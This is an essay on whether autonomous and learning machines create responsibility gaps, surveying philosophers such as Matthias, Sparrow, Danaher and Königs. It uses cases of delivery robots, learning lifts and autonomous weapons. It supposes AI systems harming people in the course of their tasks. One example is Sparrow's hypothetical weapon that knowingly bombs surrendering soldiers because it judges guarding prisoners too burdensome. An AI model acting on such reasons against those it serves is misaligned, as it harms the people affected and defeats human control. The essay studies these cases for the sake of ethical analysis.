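# Responsibility gaps in autonomous AI systems: whether they are real and whether they can be filled

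## What responsibility requires and what would count as a gap

A responsibility gap exists when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 when writing about machines that learn, and such gaps are now a standard topic in the ethics of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and medical software. Some philosophers think these gaps are a reason not to use the machines at all, while others deny that the gaps exist. They disagree partly because the word "responsible" covers several relations that usually occur together, but in an accident with a machine, one can hold without the others.

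In a hypothetical accident, a delivery robot on a pavement swerves around a bus queue and knocks down a seventy-year-old woman, who breaks her hip. One company built the robot and trained its software. A second company runs a fleet of them in the town and pays an employee to watch twelve at a time on screens. The town council issued the permit.

### One accident, six questions

The robot caused the injury, because its swerve knocked her over, and so did everyone whose work put it on that pavement. But causal responsibility alone does not make anyone blameworthy. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist holding a tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, just as she would have if she had dropped the tube on purpose, but she would be a candidate for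 punishment only in that case.

Who had a duty to prevent the fall is a separate question. The employee had to watch the screens, the builder had to test the robot near crowds, the operating company had to maintain it, and the council had to decide where it could run. Such duties come with a position, and philosophers call them role responsibilities. They exist before anything goes wrong, and someone can still be hurt even when a person fulfils them completely.

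The woman will also want to know why the robot swerved and why anyone let it run there. A person is answerable if she may rightly ask them to explain and justify their part, whether or not they were at fault. Kiener defends this idea in *AI and Responsibility* with Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener argues that the parents may still demand an account from the driver, because he caused a harm of the kind that drivers have an obligation to guard against. The driver may need to say only that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control, but he would wrong the parents by dismissing the death. Kiener grants that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, which excuses the driver. An official or public body has a duty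 of public accountability when it owes the explanation to a forum that can question and judge it, and the council owes the town this kind of accountability.

Blame requires more than any of this. A person is culpable when they deserve blame or punishment because of a fault, and so far nobody in the story has obviously committed one.

Liability is a legal duty, in this case the duty to pay her hospital bill. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it can show that it took care, so she may receive her money without anyone settling who is to blame. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent the robot from causing another such accident. It can fall on people who had no part in the first one, such as an engineer who joined the builder the week after.

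The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose 1968 list of the senses of "responsibility" still underlies most later ones, also included capacity, meaning the abilities that make someone a fit subject for blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish a minimal agent, which has something like beliefs and aims and acts on them, from a moral agent, which can also recognise and respond to moral reasons. Like most writers, they take autonomous machines to be minimal agents. If they are right, the robot lacks the capacity that blame requires, and the search for someone to blame moves to the people and organisations around it.

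### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Arguments about responsibility gaps rely mainly on two requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) states that a person is open to praise or blame for an action only if they had adequate control over it (the control condition) and were suitably aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition). In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. At least four kinds of awareness may matter here: of what he was doing, of its wrongness, of its consequences, and of what he could have done instead.

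Ignorance does not always excuse. If John works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that he should have known. Philosophers therefore usually state the knowledge condition as "knew, or should have known".

Philosophers dispute how much John should have known, and the dispute matters a good deal for machines. Some require him to have believed that an injury of just this kind might follow, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Nobody at the company that built the robot foresaw it swerving at a bus queue, but everybody there knew that a heavy machine on a pavement might knock a person over. The builder therefore has an excuse under the specific requirement but not under the general one. Michael Zimmerman holds an even stricter view, that blame for an ignorant act must trace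 back to an earlier act that the person knew was wrong when they did it. Few careless people meet that test, so his view would also excuse most ordinary negligence, and a gap that depended on it would have little to do with machines.

The control condition raises the question of when a person must have had control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment but knew of the risk and chose to drive, and the chapter concludes that lack of control does not remove responsibility. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the driver did control the decision to drive. The case supports tracing, which grounds responsibility for a harm in an earlier decision that the person did control. Tracing can also lead from one person to another. Veluwenkamp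 and Hindriks observe that if someone sabotages another person's car, the saboteur is to blame for the crash. They apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars, where a crash may be traced to negligent engineers.

A person can appear to meet the conditions for responsibility and still not be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks divide the reasons into justifications (breaking a promise to help a friend move because one's mother needs urgent care), excuses (dizziness, coercion, innocent ignorance) and exemptions (being a small child). In most alleged responsibility gaps, every human involved seems to have an excuse.

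### Degrees of autonomy, and learned behaviour

How hard it is to meet the control condition depends on what people can still do while the machine acts. At the lowest degree of autonomy, a human must approve each act, as when the robot stops at the bus queue and waits for the employee to click. At the next, called supervisory control, the machine acts while a human watches and can step in. At the highest, no human can intervene.

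The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines similar categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous weapons, built so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These categories match the three degrees only roughly, since a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch may still count as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target.

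A machine's degree of autonomy also depends on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the arms company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive says an operator must make the final decision to attack. A machine can also lack effective supervision even when someone is assigned to supervise it. If the robot swerved within half a second while the employee had twelve screens to watch, the stop button gave the employee no real control over the swerve.

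Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A machine that follows fixed rules does what its programmers wrote, though the rules may combine in ways they did not expect. A machine with learned behaviour has derived it from data, and its makers may be unable to state what it derived. Either kind can be more or less autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator in the early 1990s, but its designers had settled in advance what sort of thing it would attack. A diagnostic program trained on thousands of scans may have no power to act, since a doctor decides on the treatment, yet neither the doctor nor the designers can say exactly how it distinguishes a tumour from a shadow. Some systems also keep learning after sale, as Sony's robot dog AIBO did when it adapted its walk to its owner's house. Broadly, autonomy makes the control condition harder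 to meet, and learning does the same for the knowledge condition.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers on the subject have conflated several problems, and they distinguish four. Their term "moral accountability" roughly means answerability, and "active responsibility" means the forward-looking kind. Each of the four can be turned into a question to ask about any case. The examples below are theirs, and the one about welfare comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*.

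| Gap | Example | Question to put to a case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Does anyone deserve blame? |
| Moral accountability | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis | Can anyone explain and justify their part to those affected? |
| Public accountability | Contractors cannot or will not give reasons for failures in the software that US states use to allocate welfare | Does anyone account for the decision to a public body that can judge it? |
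| Active responsibility | A technology manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harms is not her job | Does anyone recognise the duty to prevent such harm, and are they able and willing to act on it? |

The causes differ from row to row. The doctor may give no explanation because the software is opaque, while the contractor may give none because of trade secrecy. The manager's lack of awareness may come from her training. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that active responsibility can fail even when people know their duty. Soldiers may understand the law of war and still misuse a new weapon because they lack the training or cannot resist pressure from superiors.

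Da Silva's survey of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), objects to putting all of these problems under one name. A rule that requires explainable software might restore public accountability but leave nobody to blame, and people who use the same word for both problems may think they have solved one when they have solved the other. This is a good objection. A further difficulty is that someone can bear a responsibility and fail to discharge it. The manager neglects a duty, and a contractor who refuses to give reasons may well owe them. The four questions are still useful because answering one can leave the others open, but answering "no" to one does not prove that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

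### What a true gap would be

According to Da Silva, a responsibility gap exists when people have firm intuitions that a case calls for more responsibility than the leading theories allow them to assign to anyone. The gap can be partial, as when several people are each a little to blame for something that seems to call for a great deal of blame. Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which Da Silva discusses with some approval, requires that a merely minimal agent does something, that no one is responsible for it, and that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The robot case fits this definition if no one meets the conditions for blame, since a human courier who barged past the queue and broke the woman's hip would certainly be at fault.

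Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the comparison with the courier. They argue that a minimal agent is more like a small child than an adult, and that nobody thinks blame is missing when a small child does harm. But people do then ask who was minding the child. In the handbook chapter's example, an officer arms a child soldier who kills civilians, and most people would blame the officer. So the comparison with a child redirects the demand for responsibility to whoever let the child, or the machine, act.

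They also argue, more radically, that the very idea of a gap is incoherent. A gap requires that blame be fitting and that no human can bear it. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so the two requirements cannot both be met. This argument works against any definition on which blame really is fitting. It does not work against a definition on which responsibility only *seems* called for, as in Da Silva's appeal to intuitions, but critics can then reply to every alleged gap that the appearance was misleading. Anyone who claims to have found a gap therefore has to show that no candidate meets the conditions for responsibility and that the demand for someone to answer is still justified on reflection.

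Victims are just as frustrated when the culprit cannot be found, or when institutions do nothing about a known culprit. In an example of the first situation from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a person who steps in chewing gum on the street has been wronged by someone who is fully responsible but whom nobody can identify. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes calling this an "epistemic responsibility gap" and treating misaligned control as a separate problem. In the second situation, if the employee was asleep at the screens and the prosecutor dropped the case to save money, the prosecutor has failed, but the employee is no less to blame.

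A true gap is hardest to distinguish from responsibility spread so thinly that no one's share seems to matter. This is one form of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed a little. The usual example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had provided no warning lights. The handbook chapter concludes that several people were responsible and that the only difficulty is working out how responsible each one was. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same sinking as a leading example of a gap, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to match what had happened. Both descriptions can be true. If every contributor was at fault to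 some degree, then some people meet the conditions for responsibility, and there is no gap in that sense. But their shares may still add up to much less responsibility than nearly 200 deaths seem to require, and on Da Silva's definition that shortfall is a gap.

Autonomous systems add to the problem of many hands because more people and organisations contribute to what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list those behind one automated car: its driver, the manufacturer, two software firms, the other drivers whose data trained it, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body. Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI responsibility gaps are entirely reducible to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of group agents, which are organisations that can judge and act as a unit. This is harder to accept when every contributor took proper care, because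 there are then no small faults to add up.

### Accidents with no one at fault

If everyone involved took proper care, the harm the robot causes is close to an ordinary accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes. She is not to blame, and this leaves no responsibility gap, because people accept that driving carries some risk and this harm fell within it. Da Silva makes the same point about a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. The owner may wish for someone to hold responsible, but on reflection no one thinks there must be such a person. If Kiener is right, the driver still owes the victim an account, so she is answerable even though she is not culpable.

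Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have argued that we should accept some harms from autonomous machines, as we accept that bridges sometimes collapse though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but think the analogy assumes the point in dispute, which is whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for a machine whose behaviour its makers cannot predict. Engineers and courts already have a settled standard for bridges, and drivers have one for driving on a sunny morning.

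## The argument that learning machines can leave no one responsible

People usually hold a machine's user responsible for what it does when it works as intended, and its maker when it does not. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and drew a harsher conclusion. Much of the later writing on responsibility gaps replies to one or both of them.

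### The operating manual and the learning lift

Matthias thinks that responsibility for a machine follows control over it, and that the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. The manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so a user who has it can predict the machine and decide how to act. The user accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. If the machine does something the manual does not list, the maker is responsible, because the user never had control over that behavior. The manual can be unwritten when, as with a candle, everyone knows how the product behaves. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

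Matthias says that nobody is responsible for some accidents. In his example, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, in a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says that society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

One of Matthias's examples of a learning machine is a lift system in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should learn to keep idle lifts there, and it should learn to stop when the conference ends. It learns by reinforcement, trying different ways of sending the lifts and keeping those that shorten waiting times. Some of what it tries will work badly, so Matthias regards errors as a normal feature of such a machine, not a product defect. One day the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a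 meeting, at considerable financial cost.

The programmers wrote a sound learning procedure, but the system learned the settings that stranded the executive from the traffic in that building. They may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but such a proof would not cover one particular afternoon. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer cannot justly be held responsible, because it could neither predict nor avert what happened. He does not discuss the building's owner, but his account of the manual applies to the owner too. The manufacturer can explain in the manual that the lifts adapt to traffic, but not what they will do next Tuesday, so the owner never received the control that a manual normally passes on. Nobody could have supervised the system either, because in a tower with sixteen lifts and ninety floors it handles too much, too quickly, for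 a person to follow. The executive only pressed a button. Matthias attributes the error to the machine itself but does not suggest that anyone could blame it.

Matthias thinks programmers have gradually been losing control. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find any mistake in it. A trained neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. In genetic programming, variation and selection produce the program, so the programmer writes none of it. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concludes that morality and law must find some way to deal with the responsibility gap.

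### A weapon that kills surrendering troops

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine knew they were surrendering and had reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

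Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. If they were careful, he sees two reasons to excuse them. They may have told the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle took on that risk. And an autonomous system, by its nature, can choose something that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares holding them responsible for its choices to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care.

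Armies would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the result.

Sparrow argues that nobody, including a machine, can be morally responsible unless they can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. People would also have to feel that they had wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a human's place would still put a person at risk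 of dying.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, whom armies have used in Angola and Liberia. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the moral weight of what they do well enough to be fairly punished. Sparrow's main worry is that something can be independent enough to excuse the people behind it without being responsible itself, and he expects autonomous weapons to stay in that position for the foreseeable future. Unreliability is a lesser concern, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

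Sparrow then adds the premise that a side fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. He argues that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

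### The shared argument

The two arguments have a common core:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had suitable control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks.
2. Some machines, because they learn in use or choose for themselves, do harmful things that no human could predict or prevent.
3. If no human could predict or prevent what the machine did, no human meets the conditions for being responsible for the harm.
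4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So no one is responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.
6. Some of that harm still calls for someone to be responsible.
7. So there are responsibility gaps.

Sparrow's conclusion that armies should not use these weapons also depends on the premise that just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible.

Most philosophers accept premise 1, but Matthias words it more strictly. He says an agent is responsible only if he knows "the particular facts surrounding his action", and does not mention what the agent should have known. Under that wording, the gym employee who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread would have an excuse.

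Premise 2 is most plausible for machines that keep learning while in use. If a neural network stops learning before it is sold, its engineers can at least test the version that customers will get, although no set of tests covers every situation. Sparrow relies on the machine's own capacity to choose, rather than on its unpredictability. He admits that this capacity must remain "somewhat mysterious", and he does not think that existing weapons have it.

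A machine's choice also probably would not excuse the people who built or deployed it. Adult children relieve their parents of responsibility by taking it on themselves, which Sparrow himself says a weapon cannot do. A weapon is more like a child soldier, and most people blame the officer who arms one. Sparrow could answer that this officer is guilty because it is wrong to send children into battle, but he also concludes that it is wrong to deploy autonomous weapons. If he is right, an officer who deploys one has also done something wrong and may be to blame for the deaths that follow, in which case someone is responsible after all.

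Premise 4 is the least controversial for present machines. Even someone who doubts that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer can agree that a lift controller is not an appropriate target for blame.

### Predicting an act and foreseeing a kind of harm

Premise 3 is the weakest because it moves from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody could foresee harm of this kind", which is a very different claim. The lift company could not have known that this executive would be stranded on that afternoon. But a long wait is an obvious way for a lift to fail, and Matthias himself says that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make mistakes. A company that knows this could add a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the learning part of the system would otherwise do. If such a rule was easy to add and the company left it out,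 the executive has a fair complaint.

In a footnote, Matthias considers a version of this reply in which the maker knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He answers that this does not help settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against errors. He is right that there is no guarantee, but people are often responsible for risks they know only as frequencies. A bottling company that knows one bottle in a hundred thousand will burst has to use stronger glass if it reasonably can, even though it cannot say which customer will be cut.

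This kind of fault is ordinarily called negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Another of Matthias's examples shows how negligence works together with tracing. An advanced version of Sony's robot dog experiments with its walk, discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Matthias suggests that this may be an unforeseeable development for which no one is responsible. No engineer controls the dog at the moment of the collision, and perhaps none of them had imagined that it would gallop. But they had decided to sell families with children a machine that changes how it moves. If they could easily have limited its speed and did not think to do so, they were negligent, and they are to blame for the injury because it traces back to a decision they controlled.

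Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, uses a similar case to argue against the idea of responsibility gaps. An engineer sends out a new autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can neither control nor predict with any precision. She makes no effort to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs thinks it obvious that she is responsible, and more obvious still if she knew that the risk was high or wanted the bystanders hurt. So gaps can arise only where no one was careless or malicious. He thinks that defenders of gaps need an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if it led to harm by a conventional machine but is blameless when the machine is autonomous, and that they have not given one.

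Neither Matthias nor Sparrow denies that careless people are to blame. Sparrow makes an exception for negligent programmers, and Matthias concedes in another footnote that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it seriously weakens his argument. If the seller knew of a danger and kept quiet, the seller is at fault. If the seller gave a proper warning, the buyer knew about the danger when deciding to install the lifts, and any fault may lie in that decision. Responsibility has then passed from the seller to the buyer. It would disappear only if nobody could have known of the danger, or if everyone who knew of it was right to accept it. Matthias hints at the second possibility when he adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

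### When every precaution was taken

The critics' position is harder to defend when the decision to use the machine was justified, everyone took every reasonable precaution, and the machine still caused a kind of harm that no one had foreseen. Suppose a hospital installs learning lifts because the old ones were delaying emergency patients. The maker tests them for a year, caps waiting times, gives the staff an override and tells the hospital everything it knows about how they can fail. The lifts learn to wait on certain floors with their doors open. This shortens the delays but also changes how air moves through the shaft, which spreads an infection from one ward to another. A patient dies, and the investigators agree that nobody had reason to expect it.

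The maker knew that its lifts might somehow hurt someone. But foresight counts against people because it gives them a chance to prevent the harm, and the maker's knowledge was too general for it to identify any precaution it had not already taken. So nobody at the company or the hospital is culpable.

The case also looks very much like an accident. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that blameless harms of this sort leave no gap, and that we should ask instead whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Matthias would find it hard to disagree, because he says that nobody is responsible when the remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars. He would have to explain why the loss becomes a responsibility gap if the vehicle was steering itself.

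He might answer that errors by learning machines are regular and built in, whereas a sandstorm is bad luck. Sparrow says something similar about war. He accepts that sometimes no one is responsible for an accidental death, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. But people can foresee harm that happens regularly. After the first hospital publishes its findings, a second hospital that leaves its lift doors open next to an isolation ward cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

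Himmelreich has a better test for telling a gap from an accident, which is whether a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on details the test leaves open, since one can always imagine a human who did the same thing with a good excuse. The objection is fair, but in some cases the answer is clear. A lift attendant who had left the doors open to save time would have been as innocent as the machine's makers, so the hospital case is an accident. A pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers for the machine's reasons would be a war criminal, so Sparrow's case passes the test. Yet killing soldiers who have surrendered is a familiar war crime, and anyone who builds or deploys an armed machine can foresee that it might happen. The two requirements for a gap therefore tend to conflict, because the more a harm resembles a familiar wrong, the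 more people will want someone to answer for it, and the harder it is for the makers to say that they could not have foreseen it.

A case could still meet both requirements if people foresaw the risk and were right to take it. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers much less often than human troops do, its makers cannot reduce the rate any further, and a commander uses it in a just war. It then kills forty men who have their hands up. Nobody was careless, but a human who did the same would be a criminal. This seems to be the strongest candidate for a true gap, though only culpability is missing. The commander and the makers can still be asked to explain why they used the weapon and what they knew about its risks, so they are answerable even if nobody can say why it fired. They also have a duty to try to stop it from happening again. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could still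 insist that the deaths resulted from an acceptable risk and that nobody has anything more to answer for. Whether that is enough depends on whether the families' demand for a culprit still seems justified after reflection.

### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that this demand arises because people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that they will keep doing so as robots cause more of the harm. The robots will not deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary mental capacities, and often their makers will not deserve it either. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. Danaher supports the psychological claim with experiments on punishment, and later surveys have extended this kind of evidence to machines.

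He separates this gap from the question of who pays. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate the victims, but neither can make anyone deserve punishment.

Danaher also sets a higher standard for punishment than the one applied to the robot dog. He thinks people deserve retribution only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so the engineers who forgot to limit the dog's speed could be at fault and still not deserve punishment. Even when the fault is serious, each person's share of the blame may be far too small to match the harm, because large teams build these machines. In Da Silva's terms this would be a partial gap. The retribution gap is easier to establish than the gap Matthias described, because it can exist even when several people are somewhat to blame.

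This is a different kind of gap, though. As Danaher admits, someone who believes in retribution need not be troubled by it, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries that frustrated people may find a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing seriously wrong, or lose respect for a legal system that cannot find anyone to punish. Companies might even design robots to draw blame away from themselves. Danaher also sees an opportunity, since people may be more open to arguments against retribution when there is no one to punish.

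People might blame the robot, but Danaher argues that this would satisfy their wish to punish only by deceiving them about who deserves punishment. He also considers holding a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as commanders are for their troops, but warns that managers could then be punished for things they knew nothing about.

### Whether a gap would matter

Königs doubts that there is much to worry about even if gaps exist. A common worry, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that designers and operators who can avoid blame for wrong behaviour have less reason to prevent it. Königs replies that gaps do not excuse wrong behaviour. Anyone who was careless can still be blamed, punished and made to pay compensation, so everyone still has a reason to be careful. Königs is right that careless people remain liable, but people respond to the blame they expect to receive,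 and if nobody can work out why a machine did something, it may be hard to prove that anyone was careless. The incentive could then weaken even though there is no true gap, only what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic one.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's premise about just war. The usual rules for fighting justly are to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means available. An army can obey or break each of these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. Sparrow therefore has to add responsibility as a separate rule, which he bases on respect for the enemy. Königs finds this weak. He thinks that if an autonomous weapon would save even one life, saving it matters more than expressing respect. He adds that there are other ways to express respect, such as building monuments to the dead or observing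 a minute's silence.

The point about saving lives is strong. But a widow cannot learn from a monument why her husband was killed, and Sparrow says that relatives are entitled to know. This part of his reasoning supports a requirement of answerability, because it implies that relatives are owed an explanation. When he rules out the officer and the machine, however, he asks whether it would be fair or even possible to punish them, which is a question about culpability. An army could explain the death without having anyone to punish. Sparrow's premise is most convincing as a demand for answerability, but his argument shows at most that culpability is missing.

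Danaher (2022) later went further than Königs, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and meeting one does not cancel the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to let one of them down, and she may regret it for the rest of her life even if she chose well. Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comforting but dishonest. They can make the choice and live with it, which many people admire, but others may then punish them unfairly for a decision that had no good answer. Or they can pass the choice to someone else, who then has to bear it. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, spare other people from seeing disturbing material and suffer for it themselves. Danaher suggests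 that a machine could take over some of these choices with fewer of these drawbacks, but only if people accept that no one will be responsible for the result.

Danaher claims only that this is sometimes a good thing, and he warns that some machines make the burden heavier. That is likely to happen whenever people have to tell the machine what to prefer. If a hospital board instructs a program to favour younger patients, the board has made the tragic choice itself, in advance and for everyone. His proposal also works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. The doctor was not culpable in the first place, so the machine relieves her only of the duty to choose and the regret that follows. The family of the patient who died will still want an explanation, and there seems to be little reason to welcome a system in which nobody has to give them one.

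### Being responsible and holding responsible

Some of these disagreements may be about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace them to a dispute that began with the philosopher Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On one view, being responsible is more basic than being held responsible. It depends on facts about the person, such as their knowledge and control, and resentment is at best a good guide to those facts. On the other view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, holding people responsible is more basic. Resentment, gratitude and similar reactions make up the practice of responsibility, and to be responsible is to be someone towards whom those reactions are fitting.

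Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by this distinction. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who has also written about autonomous weapons, believe in gaps and put being responsible first. Danaher, Himmelreich and Steven Kraaijeveld also put being responsible first, but Oimann and Tollon count them as sceptics about gaps. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh put holding responsible first and deny that there is a gap. No one in the sample puts holding responsible first and believes in gaps. The sample is small, and Danaher fits awkwardly among the sceptics, since he wrote in 2016 that neither robots nor their makers would be morally responsible for some harms. Still, the absence of that combination is unsurprising, because people who argue for gaps start with conditions that a person must meet to be responsible, regardless of how others feel, and conclude that no one meets them.

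This difference matters in the case of the forty dead soldiers. If being responsible comes first, we check whether the commander or the makers met the conditions for responsibility, and find that they did not. The families' anger cannot change that, and the only remaining question is whether to call the result a gap or an accident. If holding people responsible comes first, the practice can be revised. Tigard stresses that it is flexible, and Coeckelbergh that people are responsible to others, so the families' experience counts from the start. A society might come to treat anyone who sends out such a weapon as answerable, or even blameworthy, for whatever it does, and if those reactions were fitting, there would be no gap.

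It is hard to say when a reaction is fitting. If most people began to blame small children, the children would not become responsible, so fitting cannot just mean common. If we say that blaming children is unfitting because they lack the necessary understanding and control, we are again treating responsibility as prior to the reaction. The same problem arises in practice with machines, because psychologists have found that people are often willing to blame robots. Sparrow can call this a mistake, since robots lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Philosophers who ground responsibility in people's reactions need some other reason why the families should not blame the weapon.

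## Whether commanders, makers and operators fill the gap by their roles

The families of the forty soldiers could blame the officer who sent the weapon, rather than the weapon itself or nobody. People often answer for things they did not do themselves. A ship's captain, for example, may have to answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep. His role gives him duties, and the authority over other people that he needs to carry them out. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that anyone with such duties is at least a candidate for blame if they neglect them.

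Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains that, under the law of war, commanders are accountable for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them. The article argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility, because the machine, its developers and its operators all share in the decision. But the rule already covers decisions that soldiers make for themselves, so it doesn't require the commander to have made the decision. A commander can limit where and when a weapon may fire, and withdraw it after a bad report. A commander who neglects these steps is culpable in the ordinary way, and there is no gap.

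It is harder to say what he is responsible for if he took every reasonable step. *Principles into Practice* reports an analogy with a dog owner, who remains accountable when her dog unexpectedly attacks someone. Most people would expect her to pay the doctor's bill, but far fewer would blame her if the dog had been gentle for ten years and was on a lead at the time.

### A commander's control over risk

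Sparrow's charge was that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for something he could not control. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and asks what the officer did control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
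2. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, she controls the bombing. Now suppose she orders it to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and to attack any legitimate target it finds. She does not control which target it bombs, because in similar situations it would have chosen another one or none. But she does control a broader outcome, that the weapon is deployed and may or may not bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. It includes the possibility that the weapon will bomb surrendering soldiers, even though she ordered it to attack only legitimate targets.

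To show that this kind of control can be enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who has two people at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that he did not control which of them died. But he wanted someone to die, whereas the commander may have hoped for the opposite of what happened. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one of the rangers die. She may have decided well, but people can still ask her to justify the risk she took. She is to blame only if she was negligent or reckless.

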